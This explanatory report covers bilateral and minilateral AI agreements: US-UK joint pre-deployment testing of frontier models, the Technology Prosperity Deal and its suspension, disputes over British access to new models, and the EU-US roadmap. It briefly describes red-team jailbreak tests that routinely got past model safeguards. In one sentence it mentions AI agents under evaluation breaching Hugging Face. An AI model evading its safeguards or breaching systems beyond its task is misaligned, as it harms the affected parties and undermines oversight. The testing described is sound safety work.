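# Bilateral and minilateral AI agreements as a layer of international governance

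## What bilateral and minilateral AI agreements are

A bilateral AI agreement is an agreement between two governments, or between a government and the European Union, about how they will develop, test, trade or use artificial intelligence. A minilateral agreement addresses the same subjects among a small group of governments that choose one another rather than opening membership to all. In April 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models, signed a bilateral partnership that other countries soon copied. The two institutes promised to share test data on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, and to run joint red-team exercises, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Singapore signed a memorandum with the United Kingdom that November and Canada followed in June 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance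 Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. The ITU called bilateral agreements "the responsive layer of AI safety governance".

Wider forums have moved more slowly on AI and have mostly produced principles, so governments do much of their practical work on it in pairs or small groups. It is an open question whether that work helps lead to general rules or substitutes for them, and the answer may differ between agreements.

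### Two governments, a few, or many

The political scientist John Ruggie defined multilateralism in 1992 as coordination among three or more states under "generalized" principles, which specify proper conduct for a whole class of actions. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) starts from that definition and adds a later one by Vincent Pouliot, in which multilateral dialogue is also inclusive and takes place through standing institutions. Beyond the three-state minimum, Ruggie's test depends on whether the principles are general, so a private bargain among thirty governments could fail it. Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism", also in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021).

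In practice, the line between minilateral and multilateral is blurred. The G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, grew out of a meeting that the French government held at the château of Rambouillet in 1975. According to a 2007 commentary in the Taipei Times, the French wanted no more leaders than could fit into the library, but they could not keep the group that small. The Council of Europe's AI convention sets general rules, and countries as far away as Japan and Uruguay have signed it, yet two years after it opened it had 21 signatories, about a tenth the number of UN members. Natorski observes that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important AI forums. "Multilateral" is thus a better guide to which states a rule addresses than to which states took part in making it. On that reading, the G7 and the OECD, the policy organisation of mostly rich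 countries, are multilateral forums despite their size, because they write their AI texts for general use.

### What each legal form binds a government to

A treaty creates duties under international law. Its drafters mark them with the verb "shall", as in the Council of Europe convention, which says each party "shall apply" the rules to AI systems that public authorities use. A treaty can still leave its parties considerable discretion. The convention also requires each party to deal with the risks from private companies, but lets it choose how. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine declared that it would take "other appropriate measures". A government must ratify a treaty before the duties take effect. Until then, a government that has signed need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

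AI agreements between governments are usually memoranda of understanding (MoUs), signed texts that record what the two sides intend to do, rather than treaties. In June 2026, the drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN's body of jurists for developing international law, provisionally settled a three-part definition of non-binding agreements like these. Fife (2026), *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, a statement by the committee's chair, explains the definition. The agreement is in writing. The participants are states or international organisations, though ministries, agencies and territorial units may also enter into one for a state (private companies may not). And the agreement "as such does not create any rights or obligations", or other binding effects, under international law. The inclusion of ministries and agencies matters for AI because safety institutes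 and ministries sign many of the texts themselves.

The words "as such" leave open the possibility that a non-binding text has some legal effect. The Commission's rapporteur had made this general point in a 2024 report for the United Nations. Fife gave the example of a non-binding text that lawyers later use as evidence of how states understand a treaty, and noted that such a text can also have binding effects under a participant's domestic law.

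An agreement's title does not reliably show whether it is binding. A Council of Europe table of terms pairs treaty wording with its non-binding counterpart, so that "shall" becomes "will", "parties" become "participants" and "obligations" become "commitments", but it includes a warning that some states also call binding texts memorandums of understanding (MoUs). According to US State Department guidance archived in 2008, neither the title "Memorandum of Understanding" nor the verb "will" makes a text non-binding for the United States. British drafters use "will" to show that a text does not bind, but the department's treaty office recommended avoiding it in non-binding texts because it causes confusion. A plain disclaimer settles the matter, and the department suggested adding one where it might help.

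MoUs are also hard to find. The United Kingdom generally does not publish them or register them with the UN, according to a guide by the Inner Temple Library, a barristers' library in London. When a member of parliament asked for a list of MoUs with other countries, ministers replied that the government keeps no central record and leaves filing to each department, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*. Any count of AI agreements therefore includes only those that governments chose to announce.

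Joint statements and leaders' readouts are the two remaining, looser forms. A joint statement is a text that governments agree on and publish together, often after a visit, and it commits them politically to a shared wording. The British and Canadian prime ministers used one in June 2025 for the testing partnership between their countries. A leaders' readout is weaker because each government writes its own account of a conversation, and the two accounts need not match. Presidents Biden and Xi reached an understanding in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, and that understanding rests on such readouts.

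A substantive commitment is a promise of a specific act or restraint whose performance someone could check, and it can appear in any of these legal forms. A non-binding promise to test a named model together by a certain date is more substantive than a binding duty to "promote" trustworthy AI. Legal form determines whether breaking a promise is a breach of law, and in nearly all AI agreements between pairs or small groups of governments, it is not.

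### The multilateral forums in late 2026

Five forums or sets of texts come up again and again in these agreements.

- The UN General Assembly created two bodies by a single resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts and first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. It released a preliminary report in July and its first thematic brief in September, on a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating, which the UN announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, with companies, academics and civil society also present. After a launch in New York in September 2025 it held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026, Global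 Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) reported.

- The OECD AI principles are a non-binding recommendation that governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024. Other forums and national governments borrow from them, their definition of an AI system above all.

- The G7's Hiroshima Process began under Japan's presidency in 2023 and led to guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD has collected reports from companies on how they apply the code.

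- The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, but by October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, as Wahl notes in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, so it is not in force.

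- The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and went on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Hosts and themes change each time, from safety at the start to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi, and the declarations bind nobody.

Of the five tracks, only the UN's has an intergovernmental negotiation scheduled. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also hold intergovernmental consultations to agree "common understandings" on priority areas before a high-level review in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). How much governments can agree on is uncertain, since the first Dialogue's co-chairs reported that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

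### The American position at the UN

The United States, which has the strongest AI industry, has said that it does not want central rules for AI. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the country would "totally reject" any attempt by international organisations to bring AI under "centralized control and global governance" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He instead offered exports of American technology and "dealmaking and diplomacy" (UN Security Council, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025)). At the same meeting, China's vice foreign minister backed a central role for the UN. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* found that only the United States pushed back against the new Dialogue. The country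 might therefore stand outside any global agreement on how to handle an AI disaster, according to Axios (2025).

Kratsios repeated the position at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. He described the Global Dialogue as a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear" and hoped that countries' pursuit of their own AI capability would be an occasion for "bilateral diplomacy" (Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

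It is less clear how far the rejection reaches. The OECD principles and the Hiroshima code put nobody under central control, and the United States is still listed as a signatory to the Council of Europe convention. But Kratsios also spoke against international efforts that are "purely symbolic", and CSIS took the UN speech as a sign of doubt about voluntary compacts too. The statement is good evidence of what Washington prefers, but it does not show that every American bilateral agreement is a way around the UN, and it is not evidence of what the other signatory wants.

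### The case for small groups and the case against

The best-known argument for small groups is *Minilateralism* (2009), by Moisés Naím, then editor of the magazine *Foreign Policy*. It pointed out that the last successful multilateral trade deal dated from 1994, and proposed that negotiators stop trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree and instead invite the smallest number that could have the largest effect on a problem. Naím called this the "magic number" and put it at about 20 for climate change, because the top 20 polluters produced 75 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions. The number may be lower still for frontier AI. The computer scientist Yejin Choi told the UN Security Council that a handful of companies in just a few countries build the most advanced models. Small groups are also quicker. *International AI Institutions*, a review by Maas and Villalobos of proposals for new AI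 bodies, notes that "clubs" such as the G7 and the OECD can often set policy sooner because their members already agree on a good deal. Trust and secrecy also matter more for AI than for most subjects. Red-team results are in effect instructions for making a model misbehave, perhaps for making it help with a cyberattack, so a government will show them to a close ally long before it shows them to 192 other states.

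One objection to small agreements is that they exclude everyone else. Naím conceded that uninvited countries would call the method undemocratic, and answered that small deals should stay open to any country willing to play by their rules. But latecomers would then be accepting rules they had no hand in writing. Sierra Leone's foreign minister made this complaint to the Security Council about AI, where a few countries and companies do most of the developing and the regulating. Defenders reply, in the Carnegie Council's (2013) summary, that an undemocratic deal is better than none. That is true only if the wider talks would have failed and the small group does what it promises, and neither has been established for AI. *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009), a response on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected that Naím's side of the debate all but ignored legality and norms. Small agreements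 can also duplicate existing work. A UN advisory body had found "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" on AI by 2024, and every new pair of signatories can add another. Small groups also make it easy for a strong government to choose the forum that suits its interest. Governments do this with large bodies too. Russia told the Security Council that AI did not fit the Council's mandate and that Western states were overrepresented there. With bilateral deals, though, the stronger side can choose its partner as well as the forum, and a partner that wants chips or access to models is in a weak position to ask for common rules. Trade, climate and arms control offer a longer record than AI does for judging these arguments.

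### Four relations to a wider forum

A small-group agreement can refer to a multilateral forum, feed into it, substitute for it or undercut it. One agreement may do several of these at once, and some do none of them. Showing each relation requires a different kind of evidence.

An agreement refers to a forum when its text names one of the forum's instruments, such as the OECD principles or the Hiroshima code. General phrases about "international norms" do not count, because readers cannot look up what they refer to. This relation is the easiest to establish but the least informative, since a reference requires almost nothing of the signatories and does not show that they changed anything because of it.

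Showing that a small group's work fed into a larger forum takes more evidence. Wording, methods or people from the group have to turn up later in the forum, as when a G7 text repeats a sentence from a bilateral draft or an international body adopts a test that two institutes designed. Dates matter, and so does the possibility of a common source. If two governments and the OECD use the same definition of an AI system, the two governments may have copied it from the OECD. The Hiroshima code is a possible example of feeding in, because American and EU officials had begun to work on it between themselves, and researchers can test this by checking drafts and dates.

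An agreement substitutes for the forum only if the parties do a piece of work in the small group and decline to do that same work in the forum. Two countries that test models together have not replaced the UN if nobody ever proposed that the UN should test models. The American statement of 2025 partly meets the second condition for the United States, but not for its partners. At the same Security Council meeting, the British deputy prime minister supported working through the UN. The American government could therefore see a deal between the two countries as a substitute for the UN, while the British government sees it as a supplement.

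An agreement undercuts a forum when it makes the forum's task harder. It does this most clearly when it conflicts with a wider commitment. For example, a government that had promised in a treaty to oversee private developers could not keep a later promise to exempt a partner's companies from that oversight. An agreement can also reduce a government's reason to join a wider one. A country that already gets advanced chips and test results from an ally has less to gain from general rules that would offer the same things with more conditions. This effect is much harder to prove, because it depends on what the government would have done without the deal. A change of position soon after signing would be evidence, and officials giving the deal as their reason would be stronger evidence. A government's absence from a wider agreement is not enough, because it may never have wanted to join.

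## The United States and the United Kingdom: joint testing of AI models

The partnership between the American and British safety institutes is based on two documents. The Biden administration and Rishi Sunak's government signed a memorandum on AI safety in April 2024. In September 2025, Donald Trump's administration and Keir Starmer's government signed a much broader technology deal, which reworded the institutes' mission and tied the whole agreement to trade talks.

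### The April 2024 memorandum

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments accepted a role in safety-testing the next generation of models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Britain launched its AI safety institute at the summit, and the United States announced its own the same month. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed the memorandum on 1 April 2024. Donelan's written statement to MPs, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024), presented it as a way for the institutes to keep the promises governments had made at Bletchley.

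The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the key elements of the US–UK agreement and lists what the partners "intend" to do. The general aim is an "interoperable" programme of work, meaning that each institute keeps its own programme but the two fit together. The summary also lists five specific intentions.

- The institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods, infrastructure and processes behind the tests. The summary does not define how much they must share, so it would be hard to show that they had failed.

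- They would carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. This is the only clause with a number in it, and it is a modest promise, since testers need no special permission to use a model that is already open to the public.

- They would work together on technical research, both to add to international scientific knowledge of frontier models and to bring the two countries' policies on AI safety closer together.

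- They would "explore" exchanges of personnel. A few meetings about the idea would satisfy that wording.

- They would share information across the whole range of their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

The word "contracts" matters because neither government builds frontier models. The institutes get early access to them from companies, under agreements that can limit what a tester may pass on. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes the memorandum as an agreement to "share model access", among other things, but the government's summary does not mention this. Even if the two sides did agree to it, an institute could share only the access that a company allowed it to share.

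In the last part of the summary, the partners say they "remain committed" to developing similar collaborations with other countries and intend to work with other governments on international standards for safety testing. Donelan told MPs that this would happen both bilaterally and in existing multilateral forums, including the Seoul summit that Britain was to co-host the following month. The summary is one of the plainer statements in bilateral texts on AI that two governments meant their work to extend to other countries.

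### The two joint tests

The institutes needed developers' cooperation to test models before release. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and planned to work with its British counterpart on safety feedback to the companies. The British institute already had some access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the time that the British institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June, according to TechRepublic.

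The first joint test was of an upgraded version of the same model, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The test covered four domains: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. According to the technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first tried their tests on a small set of practice tasks and checked the results for faults that might make the model look weaker than it was. They then adjusted the prompts and test environments and ran the full set.

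In many of the tasks, the model acted as an agent, working in a series of steps. The testing software sends the model a description of the task, a list of the tools it can use and a record of what it has done so far. The model writes out its reasoning and proposes a command. The software runs the command in a sealed-off virtual computer, adds the output to the record and sends everything back. The loop continues until the model finishes or runs out of steps. The institutes also ran the tests on the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o for comparison.

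The testing was joint only in a limited sense, since each institute ran its own tests on its own tasks and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. Only the American institute published biology results. The British institute withheld its own, and did so again in the next test. The American institute used LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research that PhD-level experts had also answered to provide a human baseline. Without tools, the model scored well below the experts on everything except reading tables. With bioinformatics software, it outscored them on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

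Both institutes also tested the model's safeguards with "jailbreaks", which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The American testers used publicly known jailbreaks and got past the safeguards in most cases. The British testers added some of their own and routinely got past the safeguards. According to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an overview from NIST, the American institute's parent agency, these results matched earlier research on other AI systems.

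The second test was of OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. It covered the same areas as the first test, except for safeguards. The American testers had help from the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA on cyberattacks, and from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security on biology. The version of o1 they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so staff rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* warned that a version better adapted to tools might have scored higher.

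The main scores are now of historical interest. The best score among the comparison models is in brackets.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | American | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| "Apprentice" level cybersecurity challenges | British | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving a machine-learning model | American | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
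| Software engineering | British | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | British | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The machine-learning score runs from 0 per cent for no improvement to 100 per cent for the best humans had achieved. The other rows give the share of tasks the model completed.

The two institutes got opposite results on cybersecurity. In the American tests, the upgraded Sonnet did slightly worse than the best comparison model and o1 did clearly better, while in the British tests Sonnet did better and o1 did worse. Some of this is noise. The gap between 32.5 and 35 per cent on 40 challenges is a single challenge, and NIST cautioned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. But the tasks also differed, since the American institute used only public challenges, while 32 of the 47 British ones were privately developed. Each institute's results alone would have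 led a reader to rank the models differently, which is a decent argument for having two testers.

All the comparison models in the December test had also been in the November one, but their scores changed between the two reports. In November none of them scored above 36 per cent on the British apprentice-level challenges, but in December the best scored 46 per cent. On the American machine-learning tasks, the upgraded Sonnet scored 57 per cent in November, but no comparison model, including Sonnet, scored above 49 per cent in December. The changes that staff made to their agents may explain part of the difference. The institutes did not yet have the stable, shared method that the memorandum had listed first.

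The companies received the findings before they released the models. The institutes published the findings four weeks after Sonnet's release and about two weeks after o1's. A disclaimer in the technical report on Sonnet cautions against reading the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit to release. So the tests informed the developers, but neither institute used them to approve or block a release.

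Neither test strictly met the memorandum's only measurable commitment, to test a publicly available model, because the institutes tested both models before their public release. Testing before release was harder to arrange than what the governments had promised, so it would be pedantic to count this as a failure. In any case, the institutes also tested an openly available model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with Singapore's institute between October and November 2024, as a pilot for a new international network of such bodies.

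The pilot is useful mainly for the discrepancies it exposed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the three institutes got results more than five percentage points apart on the same set of school mathematics problems. They shared code and logs, went through the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how their software read the model's answers and how long it allowed those answers to be. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4. On a reading-comprehension test, the American institute scored the model almost ten points higher than the British one did, largely because the American staff had spent more time on the prompts. An agreement to share results is therefore worth little until the testers also agree on how to produce them.

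### New names and less visible joint work

By September 2025, both governments had dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025, according to a note added to UK AISI's *Pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic’s upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

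Both bodies continued testing under their new names. In 2025 they examined Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", a defence that detects and blocks jailbreaks, before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* states that each body evaluated several versions under its own agreement with the company. The two bodies were therefore working in parallel for one developer, and it is unclear how much the two governments shared with each other.

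CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and a spokesperson said that the 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI now had updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The American government thus had its own direct agreements with five of the country's leading developers. The British institute's access to the same companies still depended on their voluntary cooperation.

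### Did the 2024 memorandum help wider forums?

The memorandum refers only weakly, if at all, to wider forums. The British summary mentions that both governments announced their institutes in November 2023, but it does not name the Bletchley declaration or any OECD or G7 text. Donelan made the link to the summits in her statement to parliament, which gave the British government's position and not that of the United States.

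The view that the agreement fed into something larger has stronger support. The governments promised to build similar links with other countries, and within months their institutes were leading a pilot for a wider group, with the stated aim of informing the next summit in Paris. The network also took on people and working habits from the two institutes. But the Llama pilot ran in the same weeks as the work on Sonnet, with Singapore as a third leader, so it is hard to tell which methods came from the bilateral work and which the three developed together. The network was also a small group, and the pilot's aim of informing a summit is much weaker evidence of wider influence than a summit text adopting a method would be.

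The memorandum did not substitute for a wider forum. At Bletchley, governments had themselves taken on the role of testing AI models, and the United States and Britain were not refusing to do the same testing elsewhere. There is also no good case that the memorandum undercut such a forum, since it conflicted with no wider commitment and Britain co-hosted the next summit a month after signing it.

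### The Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025

The two governments signed the second text at Chequers, the British prime minister's country house, on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology, with shorter passages on 6G networks, research security and investment. The institutes' partnership is the last item in its AI list.

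Under their 2024 agreement, the two countries were to develop shared evaluations and test at least one model together. Under the 2025 Technology Prosperity Deal, they would work towards a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" through best practice in metrology (the science of measurement) and standards, a better understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchanges of staff. The 2025 text drops the promises to run a joint test, share information generally and build similar links with other countries. Its AI section does not contain the word "safety", though its nuclear section does. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership.

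The new text doesn't show that the institutes stopped caring about dangerous capabilities. Their work in 2024 was roughly to understand what the most advanced models can do, and "metrology" is a fair name for the problem that the Llama pilot exposed. But they could satisfy the new text without ever testing a model together.

Most of the AI section covers other subjects. The governments intended to set up joint research programmes in areas such as biotechnology and precision medicine, with automated laboratories and shared computing power. They also intended to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and promote American and British AI exports across the "full stack" of chips, data centres and models. Kratsios described the deal as the United States exporting its "world-class tech stack". Much of that stack is American, so the export clause favours the United States more than its wording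 suggests.

The memorandum states that it creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither side to spend money. It does set out more formal procedures than the British summary of 2024 shows: a working group of ministers within six months, a yearly review, and an exit clause that lets either government leave by giving notice, which takes effect after 180 days if the two cannot agree on a date. But the deadlines for the working group and first review run from the day the memorandum becomes operative, which happens only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a separate trade agreement the two governments reached in May 2025. The text does not define substantive progress or specify who judges it. In practice, either government could delay the AI work over a trade dispute, such as one about food standards.

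### Suspension and partial revival

In December 2025, within three months of signing its technology deal with Britain, the United States suspended implementation. Kratsios wrote on X that Britain would have to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before the deal could resume. American officials were frustrated that Britain would not compromise on non-tariff barriers such as rules on food and industrial goods, according to a Financial Times report cited in Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal*. The British government said it hoped to resume work as quickly as possible. Neither side's published complaint concerned AI testing.

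Talks restarted in February 2026, the Financial Times reported, but made little progress on the two hardest subjects, Britain's digital services tax and its online safety rules. The tax takes 2 per cent of what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. In August the government of Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, was willing to discuss the tax, and Politico reported that Britain would drop it once a "global solution" was in place. Washington had threatened 100 per cent tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. In late October, Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, judged that the deal was only tentatively back under discussion. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, and some of those pledges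 had since fallen through.

In June 2026 Peter Kyle, the British business secretary, suggested that Britain and the EU explore a technology partnership similar to the unfinished US-UK deal, according to *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026).

The suspension probably harmed model testing less than the rest of the package. The 2025 text says that it does not alter existing agreements between the two governments, so on paper the 2024 memorandum stayed as it was. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), Anthropic first left the British institute, AISI, out of its pre-release evaluations in September 2026, when it withheld a model. AISI had therefore kept its place in those evaluations through nine months in which the technology deal was suspended or under renegotiation.

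The AI part of the 2025 deal does not refer to any of the wider forums, although the quantum section mentions multilateral activities to prepare for standards and the passage on 6G mentions standards bodies. This makes it hard to say which wider efforts the deal's AI work could contribute to. The institutes' work on measurement might one day inform an international standard, but the text drops the 2024 intention to pursue such standards with other governments.

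The two signatories differ on whether the deal substitutes for a forum such as the UN. The deal closely resembles the exports and dealmaking that Kratsios offered the UN Security Council six days after the signing, but Britain backed the UN at the same meeting and evidently saw no need to choose between them. It is hard to name any work in the deal that the UN would otherwise have done, since joint medical research and the promotion of chip exports were never on its agenda.

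On its face, the deal does not undercut international forums, since it provides for cooperation within the two countries' international obligations. The trade condition is more worrying because it lets Washington withhold technical cooperation until Britain changes its digital rules. A government under such pressure might be slower to accept new obligations elsewhere, for instance by ratifying the Council of Europe convention. So far the pressure has been over a tax and online safety law, and any effect on AI forums is speculative.

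### Access to new models in autumn 2026

In 2026 the White House took a much closer interest in who could use new frontier models. In June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, the first time it had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By July it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

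On 1 September Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for a new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 was open to general use, while Claude Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and was available only to vetted users. Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1's cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model it had released. METR, an independent evaluation group, had done external testing, but AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

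The reason became clearer three weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, and was meant to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Neither the White House nor the two companies commented publicly. Politico's sources were the senior official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Deccan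 Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

By then Anthropic had already launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the affair as the institute's second blow in a month.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters repeated the report without confirmation from the companies or the White House, and interpreted the reversal as a sign that the US was softening its position on international safety work (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two days before the Telegraph's report, a new White House task force had said that developers must report security incidents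 involving their models.

The reversal came 17 days after the first report. In that time the United States broke no promise in the published summary of the 2024 memorandum, which lists no right of access and makes even information sharing subject to national law and contracts. The 2025 deal has no access clause either. A request from one office was enough, at least for Anthropic, which appeared to have gone along with it. Washington did not have to give notice, invoke an exit clause or announce anything.

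The basic weakness of the arrangement is that Britain's testing body, AISI, depends on access to models owned by American companies. AISI is highly regarded, and Bloomberg called it the best-funded government-backed AI institution in the world, but the companies let it test their models voluntarily and have strong reasons to stay on good terms with their own government. Britain therefore needs the consent of both the companies and Washington, and neither text helps it much if one of them refuses. A clause promising access would at least have made the September request a breach that a British minister could point to.

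However, there are good reasons not to read too much into the episode. The request was for the American review to come first and was not a permanent refusal. The security argument was plausible for a model with unusually strong cyber capabilities. Britain was not singled out either, since Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations and the White House had restricted GPT-5.6 within the United States. AISI could presumably still use the technology through Fable 5.1, like any other customer, although that version's stricter safeguards block some of the behaviour a tester wants to measure.

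The official's claim about a standing policy is harder to assess. AISI had tested Anthropic's models before release in 2024 and 2025, so a rule that kept models from British testers until the American review was over must have been either recent or loosely applied. We can't tell which, because one side's sources are anonymous and the other side has not commented.

The episode also does not show that a multilateral testing body would have done better. A UN laboratory that depended on voluntary access to American models would have been in the same position as AISI, and probably a worse one, because the US government trusts few governments as much as the British. Wider membership would help only if developers or their home government were required to provide access, and no existing forum has created such a requirement.

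Military cooperation, meanwhile, was expanding. On 22 September, two days before Politico's story, Burnham met Trump in New York and announced that work had begun on a defence partnership on AI and autonomy. Under it, the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office are to speed up the delivery of "trusted, interoperable capabilities". The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), contains no commitments that an outsider could check, and the partnership has no stated link to any forum that discusses military AI. Burnham was in New York for the UN General Assembly, where he planned to argue for closer international cooperation on AI, and he said that Britain would return to the subject when it hosts the G20 in 2027.

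## The United States and the European Union: the Trade and Technology Council roadmap

The United States had been working on AI with the European Union for more than two years before it signed its testing memorandum with Britain. The US and EU worked through the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), which they set up in 2021 to ease trade frictions and coordinate technology policy. American cabinet members and European commissioners co-chaired the council. They held six ministerial meetings, the first in Pittsburgh in September 2021 and the last under Biden in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024.

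AI was on the agenda from the start. Before the Pittsburgh meeting, EU member states received a draft AI statement in a Council of the European Union working paper, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The draft proposed a "common toolkit" for measuring and evaluating biometric identification, including facial recognition. In April 2021, the European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act, a binding law that sorts AI systems by the risk of their use and requires checks on high-risk systems before they are sold. The United States relied mostly on voluntary guidance, such as the risk management framework that its standards agency, NIST, was drafting. An American company that followed NIST's guidance would still have to satisfy the European law, and it would have to do much of the work twice if the two sides defined terms or measured properties differently.

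### What the roadmap promised

The EU-US Trade and Technology Council's main AI text is the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), which ministers launched at their third meeting that December. The roadmap is non-binding, and the Commission sent it to member states for endorsement under the EU's procedure for such instruments, as the Council of the European Union's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) shows. The roadmap acknowledges that the two sides may disagree about who should assess risks, whether the law should require a risk management system, and how far to rely on voluntary measures. It therefore proposes only work compatible with both systems.

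- **Terminology.** Experts would work out "interoperable" definitions of terms such as risk, harm, bias, robustness and safety, so that a reader of one side's rules could understand the other's.

- **Standards.** The two sides would identify international standards that interested them both, starting with trustworthiness, bias and risk management, and cooperate in the bodies that write them.

- **Measurement tools.** They would build a public online hub of metrics and methods for measuring whether an AI system is trustworthy. The roadmap specifies that the choice of tools "does not constrain or prejudge" either side's regulation.

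- **Monitoring.** They would keep a tracker of existing and emerging risks, based partly on data about AI incidents, and develop compatible tests.

The standards work had the clearest route into law. Under the AI Act, a company can show that it meets the legal requirements by following European "harmonised" standards. European standards organisations write these, but they can also adopt a suitable international standard and propose it as a harmonised one. If American and European experts agreed on a good text at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), it could become a way to comply with EU law without either side changing its legislation.

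At a public event on the roadmap, officials said it left both sides with full autonomy. The summary in the European Commission's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023) states that the "TTC will not produce standards".

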